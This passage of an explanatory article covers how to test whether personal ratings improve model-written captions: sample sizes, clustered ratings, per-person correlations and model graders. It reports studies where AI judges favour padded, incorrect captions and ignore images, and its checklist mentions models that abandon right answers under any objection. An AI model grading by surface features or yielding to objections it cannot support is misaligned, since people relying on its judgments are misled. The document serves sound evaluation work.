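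*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 650,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 75 independent ratings in each condition, a real gain of 0.12 would reach significance only about one time in six.

Comparing two versions of the same item is much more efficient. An easy part tends to get a good description both times, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared component. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for the same reason when two models answer the same questions. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is

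0.80² + 0.75² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.2425,

and the number of pairs needed is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2425 / 0.12² ≈ 130. The correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation between the two scores | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 650 |
| 0.5 | about 330 |
| 0.8 | about 130 |

The 0.8 is an assumption and may be too high if the model rewrites everything from scratch. A small pilot can give a better estimate.

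Even 130 pairs may be too few, because some of the 0.12 gain may come from simply making a second attempt. If the ratings accounted for half of the gain, the comparison between revisions with and without ratings would have to detect a difference of 0.06. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs, so the comparison would need about 530.

Five conditions also allow ten comparisons, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It's best to choose in advance the few comparisons that matter and correct for their number. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's method for this. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the number of pairs needed from 130 to about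 190.

Few individuals will rate that much. With 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, a person can reliably detect a gain of about a third of a point. That may be enough for private use, since a smaller gain is hardly worth rating captions for. But a small test that finds no gain doesn't show that the ratings are useless. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of feedback on computer code, one wording change appeared to raise a model's score by 27.6 points. The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so the paper concludes that it can neither show nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

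### Why three descriptions of one part are not three results

These calculations assume independent ratings, but the 75 descriptions in the Autodesk study came from 25 parts. If GPT-4o mistook a spacer for a washer in one description, it probably did so in the other two descriptions of that part, and all three got low scores for the same reason. The second and third descriptions therefore add less information than descriptions of two new parts would.

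The design effect measures the loss. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of descriptions per part and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. With three descriptions per part and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so ratings of 75 descriptions are equivalent to about 38 independent ratings. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 25. In a paired test, ρ is the correlation between the gains. If it is 0.5, a test that needs 130 independent pairs would need about 260 pairs of descriptions, from nearly 90 parts.

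The loss can be severe. The code study ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 468 paired runs gave about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks. Miller reports a similar problem with DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

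An easy remedy is to average the scores for each part and analyse the averages. Spending the rating budget on more parts also makes more sense than spending it on more descriptions of each. Repeated outputs still reduce the chance variation in what the model writes. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

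### Scoring each person separately

Pooling ratings from several people can also hide a model's failure to predict which photographs each person prefers. Suppose a generous person rates four photographs 5, 4, 5 and 4, and a harsh person rates them 2, 1, 2 and 1. A model predicts 4, 5, 4 and 5 for the generous person, and 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the harsh one. It has every preference backwards, so the Spearman correlation for each person is −1. But the correlation across all eight ratings is 0.6, because the model correctly predicts higher ratings from the generous person than from the harsh one.

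Ryu and Yanaka warn that earlier work on PARA, the collection of rated photographs, mainly reported pooled correlations of this kind. They found that simple numerical adjustments for each person, applied equally to all the images, can raise these correlations. As a baseline, they tested an adjustment that subtracts a model's average error for each person from every prediction for that person. With 100 ratings per person, this raised R², which measures how close predicted scores are to real ones, from −0.571 to −0.310 for Qwen3-VL 2B. The average per-person correlation stayed at 0.504 because the adjustment can't change the order of anyone's pictures.

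Averages of per-person correlations leave out anyone for whom the model gives every picture the same score. With ten ratings in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B did this for 120 of the 200 people who had rated artworks. A report should therefore state how many people were left out next to the average. The error bars should also reflect differences between people if they are to support a claim about people in general. Ryu and Yanaka drew 2,000 random samples of 200 people from their group, with repeats allowed, and recorded how much the average varied.

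### When a model does the grading

Having a model rate every caption in the five conditions would save people a lot of work, but the model may give higher ratings to captions for something that differs between the conditions and that nobody wants.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* includes a test of this, PreferenceHack. A judge must choose between a good answer and a bad one that GPT-4o-mini has made superficially attractive by padding it, turning it into a list or giving it a cheerful tone. In the three sets with images, the good answer is a correct caption and the bad one also contains a factual error. Each set has 920 test pairs. The table shows how often the judge chose the good answer, where chance is 50%:

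| Judge | Images, padded | Images, list | Images, cheerful | Text, padded | Text, list | Text, cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 55.8% | 87.7% | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 48.3% | 82.2% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight examples | 25.4% | 53.9% | 80.6% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28.3% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |

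GPT-4o chose the padded, incorrect caption more than three quarters of the time, although the printed instructions were to ignore length, style and tone. Eight examples of correct choices hardly helped Qwen2.5-VL. A cheerful tone misled the judges much less, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini had to remove the useful information from the cheerful text answers, which made them easy to reject.

The text results for padding look worse than they probably are. The good answers were short summaries by Reddit users, and the padded ones were longer summaries of the same posts with no deliberate errors, so a sensible reader might sometimes prefer the longer one. The image results are better evidence because the padded caption is wrong. But the sample code printed in the paper doesn't pass the judge any images. The paper calls the samples illustrative, but if the real test worked the same way, the judges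 could not check the captions against the images.

A newer benchmark, *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), directly tests whether judges use the picture. In it, 26 models scored answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10, then scored the same answers again after the image was replaced with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture. A good judge should give a much lower score the second time. The measure is the average drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5.

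| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |

With black images, GPT-5.1's scores fell by only the equivalent of a drop from 9 to about 7.5. A judge like that would give "He repairs his boat" a good mark without seeing the net. Newer versions of these models may do better, but the large gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 shows that a leading model is not necessarily a good judge. Anyone can repeat the check with 20 captions and a black image.

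If a model does grade the captions, a person should also rate a sample from every condition, and the gap between their scores has to be about the same in each. Suppose the model's scores are 0.3 points above the person's for captions written without ratings and 0.6 above for captions written with them. The two sets of scores may still correlate well, but the model's scores will overstate the gain from the ratings by 0.3 points.

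### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions are equally good with and without ratings | The second attempt produced the gain, or the test is too small | Calculate the smallest gain the test could detect |
| True and shuffled ratings work equally well | The model ignores the scores, or the scores hardly vary | Reverse the scale and see whether the captions get worse |
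| Another person's ratings work just as well | The two people share a standard | Test on items that they scored differently |
| Revisions improve but held-out captions don't | The model fixed individual facts or copied corrections | Search the revisions for wording from the prompt |
| The gain disappears when someone rates the originals again | Regression to the mean, or a change in the rater's mood | Rate originals and revisions in one random order |
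| Right answers become wrong | The model gives in to any objection | Include answers that were right and count how many change |
| Every predicted score is the same | The model learned the usual score but no preferences | Ask which of two pictures the person would prefer |
| The pooled correlation is high but per-person correlations are low | The model learned who rates generously | Report the average of the per-person correlations |
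| A model grader reports a gain that people don't see | The grader rewards length or format | Compare word counts and have people rate a sample from each condition |
| A model grader gives good marks to captions with factual errors | The grader makes little use of the picture | Have it grade the same captions with a black image |
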